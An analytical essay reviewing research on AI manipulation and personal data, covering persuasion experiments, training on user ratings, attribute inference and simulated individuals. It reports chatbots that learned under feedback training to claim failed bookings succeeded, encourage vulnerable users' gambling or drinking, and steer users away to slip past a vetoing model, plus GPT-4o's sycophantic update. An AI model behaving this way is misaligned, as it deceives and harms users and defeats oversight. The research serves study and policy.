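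In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. Using far more manipulation often didn't produce better results. In policy, Gemini was about equally effective with and without the instructions, and either way it changed minds more often than the cards did. In finance, Gemini with the instructions was better at strengthening beliefs that participants already held, but no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to invest their bonus. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, but they may not have caused it. Perhaps the model turned to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

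The evaluation shows why a persuasion score can't be used to measure manipulation. If a limit on data left an AI as persuasive as before but made it use honest arguments instead of threats, an experiment that measured only opinions would find no benefit. Such an experiment would also miss the harm if an AI without data made up for the loss with more deception.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues did not give Gemini profiles of the participants, and they left highly personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future research. Researchers could run the same experiments with and without behavioral records to see whether the records changed the number of manipulative replies, the number of people who handed over money, or both.

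### Sensing and adjusting

In all of these experiments, the AI received its data before the conversation. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and longtime developer of augmented reality, thinks that sensing people's reactions during the conversation is more dangerous. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), he compared conversational AI to a control system. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, adjusts the heating, and measures again. An AI could similarly adjust its approach after each of a person's reactions until the person gave in. Human salespeople do something similar, but an AI could pick up signals they would miss and do this with millions of people at once. If Rosenberg is right, limits on stored records would not address the main danger.

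Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The gains were 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points, about seven to eight times the gain from tailoring with data. Responding to people may well add more to an AI's persuasiveness than knowing about them in advance. But conversations also give an AI more time to present evidence, so sensing and adjusting to people's reactions can't explain the whole gain.

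Manipulating someone's beliefs is also harder than controlling a room's temperature, which a thermostat can measure directly. Heart rate is at best an indirect sign of what someone believes. A racing pulse could mean that an argument has persuaded the person, that it has made them furious, or that they have just climbed the stairs.

The most direct test so far is an experiment at Adelaide University in Australia. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors. Each person had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

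Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it didn't, a gap of 1.42 points. Across all four conversations, their opinions shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. They moved at least one point in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After they learned about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the effect on opinions did not clearly shrink. Telling people about sensing may therefore make them more critical of a chatbot without making them harder to influence. However, the conversations in which participants knew about the sensing always came last, so the order could also explain these results.

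These effects are large, but they may not come from the signals. Wei and colleagues told the chatbot to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply only when it received the signals, and these instructions might have made it more persuasive by themselves. In the conversations with sensing, about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the others. Making more statements and asking fewer questions could have made it sound more convincing even if its guesses about people's feelings were worthless.

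In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues showed judges replies that a model had written with the signals, with the instruction to use them, with both, or with neither. The judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, but in only 15.1% when it had the instruction alone. So the model needed some signal to change its behavior noticeably, but it's still unclear whether the signal had to be accurate. An experiment could test this by giving one chatbot a person's real heartbeat and another chatbot somebody else's, with the same instructions. If both were equally persuasive, taking away the sensors would achieve little.

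The experiment had only 24 participants, so the size of the effect is also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the shift in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points. Even so, the experiment is a reason to take live sensing seriously. European law already bans some emotion recognition.

### Thin profiles

The profiles in these experiments contained far less data than companies hold. Most contained a few demographic facts, a stated opinion or the answers to a survey. Even Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, who supplied more than most, list email archives, browsing history and calendars among the data they did not test. They also told their AI not to speculate about traits that people hadn't mentioned. None of these experiments compared an AI that had years of a person's purchases, searches and locations with an AI that had none of that data.

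Such records could be much more useful than a few demographic facts, because they show what people have fallen for. A note that somebody bought three useless supplements after seeing late-night advertisements is more useful to a swindler than their age and level of education. But most of the additional data might be redundant. The experiments don't show which is true, so the gain of 0.43 points is an estimate for profiles with little data, not an upper limit.

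The experiments also measured a limited range of outcomes. Most of the large ones measured political opinions, which people may defend more stubbornly than a choice between two brands of headphones. The few that involved money used small bonuses, and Meguellati and colleagues asked people which ads they preferred and whether they intended to buy, but did not observe any purchases. Researchers cannot ethically defraud people to test whether records about them help the fraud succeed, or spend a year making lonely people dependent on a chatbot, so evidence about the most serious harms will have to come from milder substitutes or from real cases.

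A more basic gap is that the experimenters chose whom the AI would talk to. Herley's analysis of scams suggests that data can be valuable because a manipulator can use them to decide whom to approach. An experiment that assigns targets at random removes this advantage. Averages can also hide it. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that nearly everyone moved by a fraction of a point, or that one person in 200 moved by 86 points and the others not at all. The two cases are much the same for a political campaign, but the second is more useful to a swindler who can find that one person.

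### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The experimenters also chose what people would talk about. In ordinary life, a chatbot meant to change someone's mind about a policy has to wait for the subject to come up or risk looking odd by raising it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups.

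For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions differ). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also estimated how many people would change sides in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign shifted it by about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

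One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and topic suggestions to the service to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. They had chosen basic income partly because it is easy to bring up when people talk about work or money. Only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, so a covert campaign on those issues would have had even fewer openings.

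But a lack of openings can't fully explain why covert persuasion had a smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did encounter the chatbot's arguments moved by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had suggested many openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. Covert arguments probably persuade less because they have to be brief. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey.

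Pushing harder would have made the campaign easier to notice. Even with this restraint, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted to change its users' politics would have to weigh a small effect against the risk of losing customers.

The chatbot had information about its users, because Velez and colleagues had asked participants who already used another AI to provide a document in which that AI described their preferences. All three groups did this, so the experiment can't show what effect the information had. But it was evidently not enough to make the covert campaign effective. Knowing someone's preferences may help an AI choose a good argument, but it doesn't make that person start a conversation about economic policy.

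More detailed records might help an AI choose a time to raise a subject without seeming odd. With access to somebody's calendar and bank balance, for example, it could bring up basic income on the day they lost a job or received a large bill. None of the experiments tested using data to choose the timing of a message rather than its wording.

An AI may have plenty of opportunities for commercial manipulation. A personal agent that orders groceries, books flights and compares insurance can influence a purchase every time its user asks for help with one. It doesn't have to change the subject, and the user expects a recommendation. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found is reassuring about covert political campaigns, but much less so about an assistant that people ask what to buy.

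## Training AI on users' reactions

In the persuasion experiments, the AI had instructions about whose mind to change and in which direction. Training on user feedback can make an AI manipulative even if nobody intends it, because the AI learns to repeat whatever users rated highly or whatever kept them using it.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe a system as having an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behavior, because training may never produce a tactic that works. But if it does, training rewards the tactic regardless of what the designers intended.

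### Recommender systems

This worry is older than chatbots. Recommender systems, which choose the videos and posts people see online, learn from clicks and viewing time. A recommender can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, but also by shifting the user's tastes toward content that is easier to supply.

Whether a system uses the second strategy depends on how far ahead it optimizes. Suppose a user clicks on 30 of every 100 varied videos. She clicks on only 20 of the first 100 angry political videos, but they change her tastes, and she then clicks on 50 of every 100. A system that maximizes clicks on the next 100 videos will show her varied ones. Over 300 videos, the varied ones get 90 clicks and the angry ones 120, so a system that maximizes the total will show her the angry ones and make her angrier.

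It is hard to find out how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders need a platform's permission to study its effects on users, and platforms rarely give it. People's tastes also change on their own, so a researcher has to estimate how they would have changed without the recommender.

### One training cycle

With a chatbot, the cycle begins when a company releases a model and records its conversations. Some users react to answers, for instance with a thumbs up or down. The company collects these answers and reactions, then trains the model to give more answers like the ones users liked and fewer like the ones they disliked. It releases the new model and repeats the process. Because users are now reacting to answers shaped by earlier reactions, a slight tendency to flatter can grow with every round.

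The best-known training algorithms need paired comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Companies pay raters to make these comparisons. Ordinary users mostly see one answer and at most rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from such single reactions. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

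For each answer, KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let r be the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the original's. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers that the new model gives. Training then tries to raise a value v:

v = σ(β(r − z)) after a thumbs up, and v = σ(β(z − r)) after a thumbs down

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. If β is 1 and z is 0, an answer with a thumbs up has a value of 1/2 at the start. The value rises to 2/3 if the model becomes twice as likely to give that answer, and to 4/5 if it becomes four times as likely. Because each doubling adds less value, the algorithm pushes the same answer less and less. Developers can also give good and bad reactions different weights.

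Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat a leading method that learns from paired comparisons, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also noted that single reactions are "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than comparisons. Researchers still build on KTO; *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts it to models that write code. KTO matters for manipulation because it turns the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free into usable training data.

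### Chatbots that learned to target the vulnerable

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this cycle repeatedly to see what a chatbot would learn. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the chatbot on both with KTO.

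In the first of four settings, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. After training, the chatbot encouraged them. It told a pharmacist who wanted to sell her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets that this was "more like a temporary loan."

In the second, users asked for help with booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave low ratings when they heard about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the trip.

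In the third, users wondered whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree emphatically, even with extreme views.

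The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their worst impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone checking a random sample of its conversations would have found little wrong.

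In that experiment, the chatbot had notes on each user that described the vulnerable ones as, for example, easily led. Banning stored profiles might not prevent the harm, because the chatbot also learned to do harm in versions that Williams and colleagues ran without notes. When the user's first message contained clear hints of vulnerability, it learned even faster than with the notes. When the hints were faint, it had trouble telling users apart after one message but managed after two. In another version, vulnerable and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart by what they said next. It ended up harming 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

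So a ban on stored profiles would not have stopped the chatbot from targeting people. But half of the users in the versions without notes were vulnerable, which limits the result. If only 2% were vulnerable, a chatbot that gave harmful answers to 75% of them and 20% of everyone else would give about 93% of its harmful answers to people who disliked them, and training would probably discourage such answers. A chatbot needs either a profile or fairly clear hints to find a small minority, though people who talk to it about their addiction may well supply those hints.

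A ban on training with users' reactions would have removed the cause of the manipulation, since the chatbot behaved well in almost all of the settings before that training.

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the harm while still training on users' reactions. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, but those tests had often missed the problem.

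The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could train on them. This often helped, but no version worked in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect. The vetoing model missed much of this, even though it had been told that hiding errors from users was deception. In the therapy setting, the veto removed the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

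Williams and colleagues used simulated users in these experiments and chose what those users would reward. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risks to always turn out well. The experiments show that feedback training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but they do not measure how many real users do.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

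On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changing how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

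*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported an internal finding that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. To choose the update, OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI chose it because of the test results.

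The company then went back to the previous version, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. So dropping the new signal probably wouldn't have solved the whole problem. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

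### What users reward

OpenAI changed so much at once that it's impossible to tell from the withdrawal how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of one kind of reaction, the "Love" hearts that users can put on an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to these hearts, then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the three versions.

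When trained with a moderate weight on hearts, the model received 9.7% more of them than the version trained without them. With a heavy weight, it received 28% more, which raised the share of answers with a heart from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The heavily weighted version also scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a model trained on experts' ratings. Its tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

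Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model also learned to say goodbye when there was no reason to. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This way of getting better ratings is fairly harmless, and a company that wants longer conversations would hardly choose it. But training produced this behavior without anyone suggesting it, and the same process could produce something worse if users happened to reward it.

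*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than the average.

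Ratings were also above average when users had evidently come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgment in a way that went against their values, often because they regretted it and said so in the same conversation. People can give an answer a lower rating only for harm they have noticed, so training on ratings should discourage mistakes that users notice quickly but do little to prevent others. Sharma and colleagues could not test how the same users would have rated a better answer, so they can't conclude that people liked these conversations because of the risky parts.

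### Which limits would break the loop

A ban on training with users' reactions would break the loop most directly. Legislators in New Jersey have proposed a limit on training with chat logs. Any such rule has a drawback, because the same reactions can help an AI learn what people value. Its wording would also matter a great deal. Han and colleagues trained one model to predict which answers would get hearts, then trained their chatbot to give answers that this model scored highly. A rule that covered only the chatbot's own training data would still allow this.

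A ban on training AI on users' reactions might also miss the choice of which version to release. Suppose engineers build five candidates without any user data, test them on users, and release the one that brings the most people back. If they do this every month, they are still selecting for whatever makes people return, as OpenAI did when it chose HH. This selection is much weaker than training, because picking one of five candidates conveys little information, while Han and colleagues' training ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each. A thorough ban would still have to cover these tests, which companies also use to find out whether a new version is any good.

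A narrower rule could ban training on engagement, such as the length of conversations or how often people return, and still allow training on ratings. It would not have prevented the behavior in Williams and colleagues' experiments or removed the signal that OpenAI added in April 2025, because both relied on ratings. Ratings can also stand in for engagement. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later.

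Limits on how long companies may keep data would do less. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. By one measure, active users engaged 10.6% more with a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations than with one trained on prompts from earlier versions. Meta's models of what raters find engaging also became outdated. On new batches of live conversations, they predicted raters' choices only 50 to 55% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. A company that had to delete everything after 30 days could retrain its model every month on new conversations, and deleting them afterwards would not remove what the model had learned.

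Retention rules may also exempt the data that feedback training uses. Anthropic keeps user-rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, according to Sharma and colleagues, who relied on this longer retention to study changes over a year.

A strict limit on retention could even prevent one possible remedy, which is to train AI on users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. To learn in June whether somebody is glad of advice they got in January, a company has to keep a record of the advice and connect it to that person. It isn't clear that the remedy would work, because, as the example of the angry videos shows, optimizing a system over a longer period also increases the reward it can get by changing people.

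Removing names and other identifying details, as Nie and colleagues did before using conversations for training, would leave the loop intact.

Letting people opt out would not do much either. Han and colleagues trained their prediction model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many hearts takes at most about 100 million messages. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If 90% of users opted out of a service that size, the remaining 80 million could supply enough messages by sending two each. People who opted out would still talk to a model trained on other users' reactions.

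### Simulated users and paid raters

A company that could not use its users' reactions could simulate users instead, as Williams and colleagues did. Their chatbot learned to manipulate without any reactions from real people, so a law on users' data would not have applied to it. But a company that simulates users decides what they reward, and has no obvious reason to invent gamblers who want encouragement. If it trains on real reactions, it gets such users whether it wants them or not. Tactics that work on simulated people also might not work on real ones.

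Paid raters are the more common substitute, and a model can learn to fool them too. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on raters' judgments taught models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. However, a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. If the rater chats with the model, though, the conversation can reveal what that rater is like.

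The effect of training also depends on what the company asks raters to judge. Nie and colleagues found that predictions of users' reactions were too easy to game to be the direct target of training. Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when polite flattery is common, and the predictions reflected this. The researchers therefore used the predictions only to help select example answers, and relied mainly on asking trained raters which answers were more engaging. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased engagement, one of them by 19.4% on the measure for active users.

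Meta could still have used most of this method if the law had forbidden it to use reactions. A ban on training with chat logs would have restricted the method more, because many of the conversations the raters judged came from real users. Engagement can rise without more manipulation, and some of the gain in engagement came from letting the characters generate pictures. But raters who judge whether an answer is engaging may reward the same flattery that users do.

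Raters who judge whether an answer is good for the user should do better, although not perfectly. Anthropic had trained a model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers when scoring them for use in training. Sharma and colleagues found that it still sometimes gave higher scores to answers that could distort a user's beliefs or judgment.

Paid raters have one advantage over users. A rater who reads a stranger's message about wanting to gamble again doesn't share the craving and will probably mark down an answer that encourages it, while the gambler might give the same answer a thumbs up.

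## What AI can infer without collecting records

A capable AI might not need much collected data to manipulate someone. It could guess relevant facts about them from a few lines they write, rely on general knowledge of how people behave, or use what similar people have revealed about themselves. A company could obey a strict limit on data collection and still run an AI that manipulates people about as well as before.

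### Guessing from a few lines of text

GPT-4 can infer that someone probably lives in Melbourne from an online complaint about always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual turn that drivers make there. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large test of this ability. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with about 11 comments each, and labeled whatever they could tell from the comments about eight attributes of each writer, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. After a commercial tool removed place names and other direct references, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

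The 85.5% figure is easy to overrate because it covers only the attributes that human readers could infer with reasonable confidence, about two of the eight per person. Profiles that revealed none of these attributes didn't lower GPT-4's score.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test on 208 Reddit users who had stated their age or sex in their profiles and had an average of 450 comments each. GPT-4o got the age right for 81% of them and the sex for 88%, even though the researchers had removed comments that gave the answer directly. The program traced each correct guess to the posts it was based on, typically about 3% of a user's history. A model that read only those posts got 52% of the answers right, while one that read the same number of random posts got 7.5%. A few posts can therefore be enough to reveal someone's age or sex, but usually only if they are the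 right ones, and a company with the person's full history is much more likely to have those.

People's own AI assistants can also reveal sensitive facts about them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the memories of invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages, for example about a hotel booking, and another AI tried to guess the fact from the reply alone. When GPT-6.1-Sol was instructed to protect the user's privacy, it never named the fact, but it might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. In 25% of cases, after correcting for lucky guesses, at least one of five replies let the other AI identify the fact within three guesses. The two models that leaked the least still did so in about 16% of cases. A hotel could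 learn from such a message that a guest has diabetes, without ever collecting a health record.

The concern in the 2023 LessWrong post was that names and email addresses would let an AI connect one company's database to another's. An AI may be able to do this without them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the accounts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, then had AI agents search the web for the people behind the accounts. The agents correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. They would probably identify a smaller share of people who were trying to hide their identities, since these users evidently weren't.

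AI models have been much worse at guessing whether someone is anxious or trusting than at guessing where they live, though a manipulator would often rather know the former. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews with more than 500 people about recent emotional experiences. The models' guesses at people's answers to a short personality questionnaire correlated with the real answers at 0.27 at most, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a small model read only about 75 words of each interview, most of its correlations were below 0.06. Guesses based on two years of Facebook posts were little better, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.31 in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*.

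Those experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Symptoms of mental illness also seem easier to detect than personality. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models rated people's symptoms from a few minutes of spoken diary. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's own reports, about the same as is usual for judgments by friends, relatives and clinicians. An AI that can detect depression from a short voice message could exploit it without seeing the person's medical records.

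### Centaur and the Psych-101 experiments

An AI that understands people in general well enough might not need to know much about any particular person. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model, to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains over 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. In many of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of several options gave the highest rewards; others tested memory or decisions about risk. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and each choice they made. Training on this text took about five days on a single graphics processor.

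Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had kept out of the training data. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant actually made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the specific experiments. Centaur also predicted choices in experiments it had not trained on, including one with a new cover story, one with an additional option and one about logical reasoning.

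Centaur predicted each choice from what the participant had done earlier in the same session, so it needed no stored records about that person. Its training data came from published research, so limiting what companies record about their users would not have affected that data.

Predicting which of two slot machines someone will try next in an experiment, though, is different from predicting whether they will believe a fake investment adviser. Psych-101 has little information about participants' ages or personalities, and most participants came from rich Western countries. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also suggests that hidden regularities in the dataset may explain part of Centaur's success.

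### Simulating particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each on their lives and their views on society. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave each transcript to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer 150 questions from a long-running social survey as that person would. They had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. For comparison, they also ran simulations using other information and had participants retake the survey two weeks later.

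| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A random fifth of the interview, about 1,300 words, improved accuracy over demographic facts by three-quarters as much as the whole interview did. People can easily write that much to a chatbot in a week. But the interview covered many topics, and 1,300 words about fixing a spreadsheet would presumably reveal less. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only to 68.7%. A rule that made companies delete old conversations but let them keep summaries would therefore preserve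 most of the conversations' predictive value.

The simulations were much less successful at predicting what people did with money. Participants also played five games in which they could share real money or keep it, and trust other players or not. No simulation predicted their choices better than guessing that everyone would behave like the average participant, and adding interviews and surveys didn't help. Participants' own choices two weeks later were a better guide, so they weren't choosing at random. This counts against the idea that AI can already simulate its victims, because a swindler cares more about what people do with money than about their views on religion or the family.

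Simulated people could also be useful for testing messages before trying them on real ones. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their simulations. Even the simulations built from interviews and surveys typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold, but they were good at predicting which effects would be larger, with a correlation of 0.92. Simulations built from one paragraph each participant wrote about themselves predicted this about as well. Five experiments are too few to rely on, but if the result holds up, a manipulator could find out which message works best on most people with very little data about any of them.

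### What similar people give away

Someone who refuses to share their data may still be easy to predict from other people's, because a person who shares data with a platform also reveals something about everyone who resembles them. *Too Much Data*, a 2022 paper by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and two colleagues, describes this as an externality, meaning a harm that one person's decision imposes on others.

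Suppose a shop wants to know how much Ana can be tempted to spend on impulse each month. With no data, its guess is typically off by $50. Ana is a nurse who works nights, and night nurses are similar enough that when the others share their data, the shop's guess about Ana is off by only $20. If she shares hers too, it is off by $10. Acemoglu and colleagues measure lost privacy by how much the average squared error of the guess falls. If everyone shares, it falls by 2,400 (from 2,500 to 100). If everyone except Ana shares, it still falls by 2,100, so her refusal preserves only an eighth of the privacy she would otherwise lose.

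Since refusing does her little good, Ana may as well give up her data for a small discount. The other nurses are in the same position, so they may all share their data even when they would all be better off if nobody did. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse.

The former ad-targeting engineer who commented on *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* reached a similar conclusion because most people fall into groups. A manipulator can match a person to a group and use whatever works on that group, so to be safe, you would need everyone similar to you to guard their privacy as strictly as you do. The commenter thought this was hopeless and that people should concentrate on not building manipulative AI.

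How much this matters depends on how much the members of a group have in common. In Park and colleagues' survey, knowing someone's age, race and party improved on guessing the most common answer by only about one percentage point. The researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the questions it would be tested on. It got 62.2% right when given only demographic facts about the person, and 75.2% when given that person's own interview and survey answers. Other people's data helped much more when the model also had data about the individual.

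The engineer was talking about groups based on behavior, which may well predict people better than demographics do. But to put Ana in such a group, an AI has to observe some of her behavior. Limits on records might prevent this if the AI needs months of her purchases, but they won't if it needs only a few minutes of conversation.

The externality is also an argument for a stricter limit, a law that stops the shop from collecting these data about anyone. The shop's guess about Ana would then stay off by $50, whether or not she or any other nurse would have agreed to share. But the shop might still have old data about night nurses, or buy data about nurses in a country without such a law, and these would be nearly as useful for predicting Ana.

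### What records still add

Records seem to add little once a conversation is under way, but they can help a manipulator choose whom to approach, or write an advertisement that people can't reply to. Public posts can replace these records for people who write a lot online, but many people don't.

Records can also show what someone has fallen for before, which may never come up in conversation. An AI could ask, but asking about past scams might put the person on guard.

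Changing moods are a more complicated case. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) scored posts by 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological measures, using three posts per user, each from a different community. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72 to 74% of the variation, and stable differences between people accounted for the rest. A profile that describes someone as confident may be wrong when they write to a support forum. Another LessWrong commenter similarly said that data become outdated because people change their minds.

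This makes old profiles less valuable, but it isn't necessarily an argument for limiting data collection. An AI can judge a person's current mood from their current message, without any records. Records would help it predict moods, for example by showing that someone is usually low on Sunday evenings, so it could choose the right time to write. Harry and colleagues' percentages are also uncertain, because the variation they report within a person includes measurement error. Their two methods of scoring the same post hardly agreed on individual traits, with an average correlation of 0.06. Harry and colleagues argue that the variation isn't just noise, partly because the two methods agreed much better on the overall shape of each profile.

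### Chesterman's rules on inference

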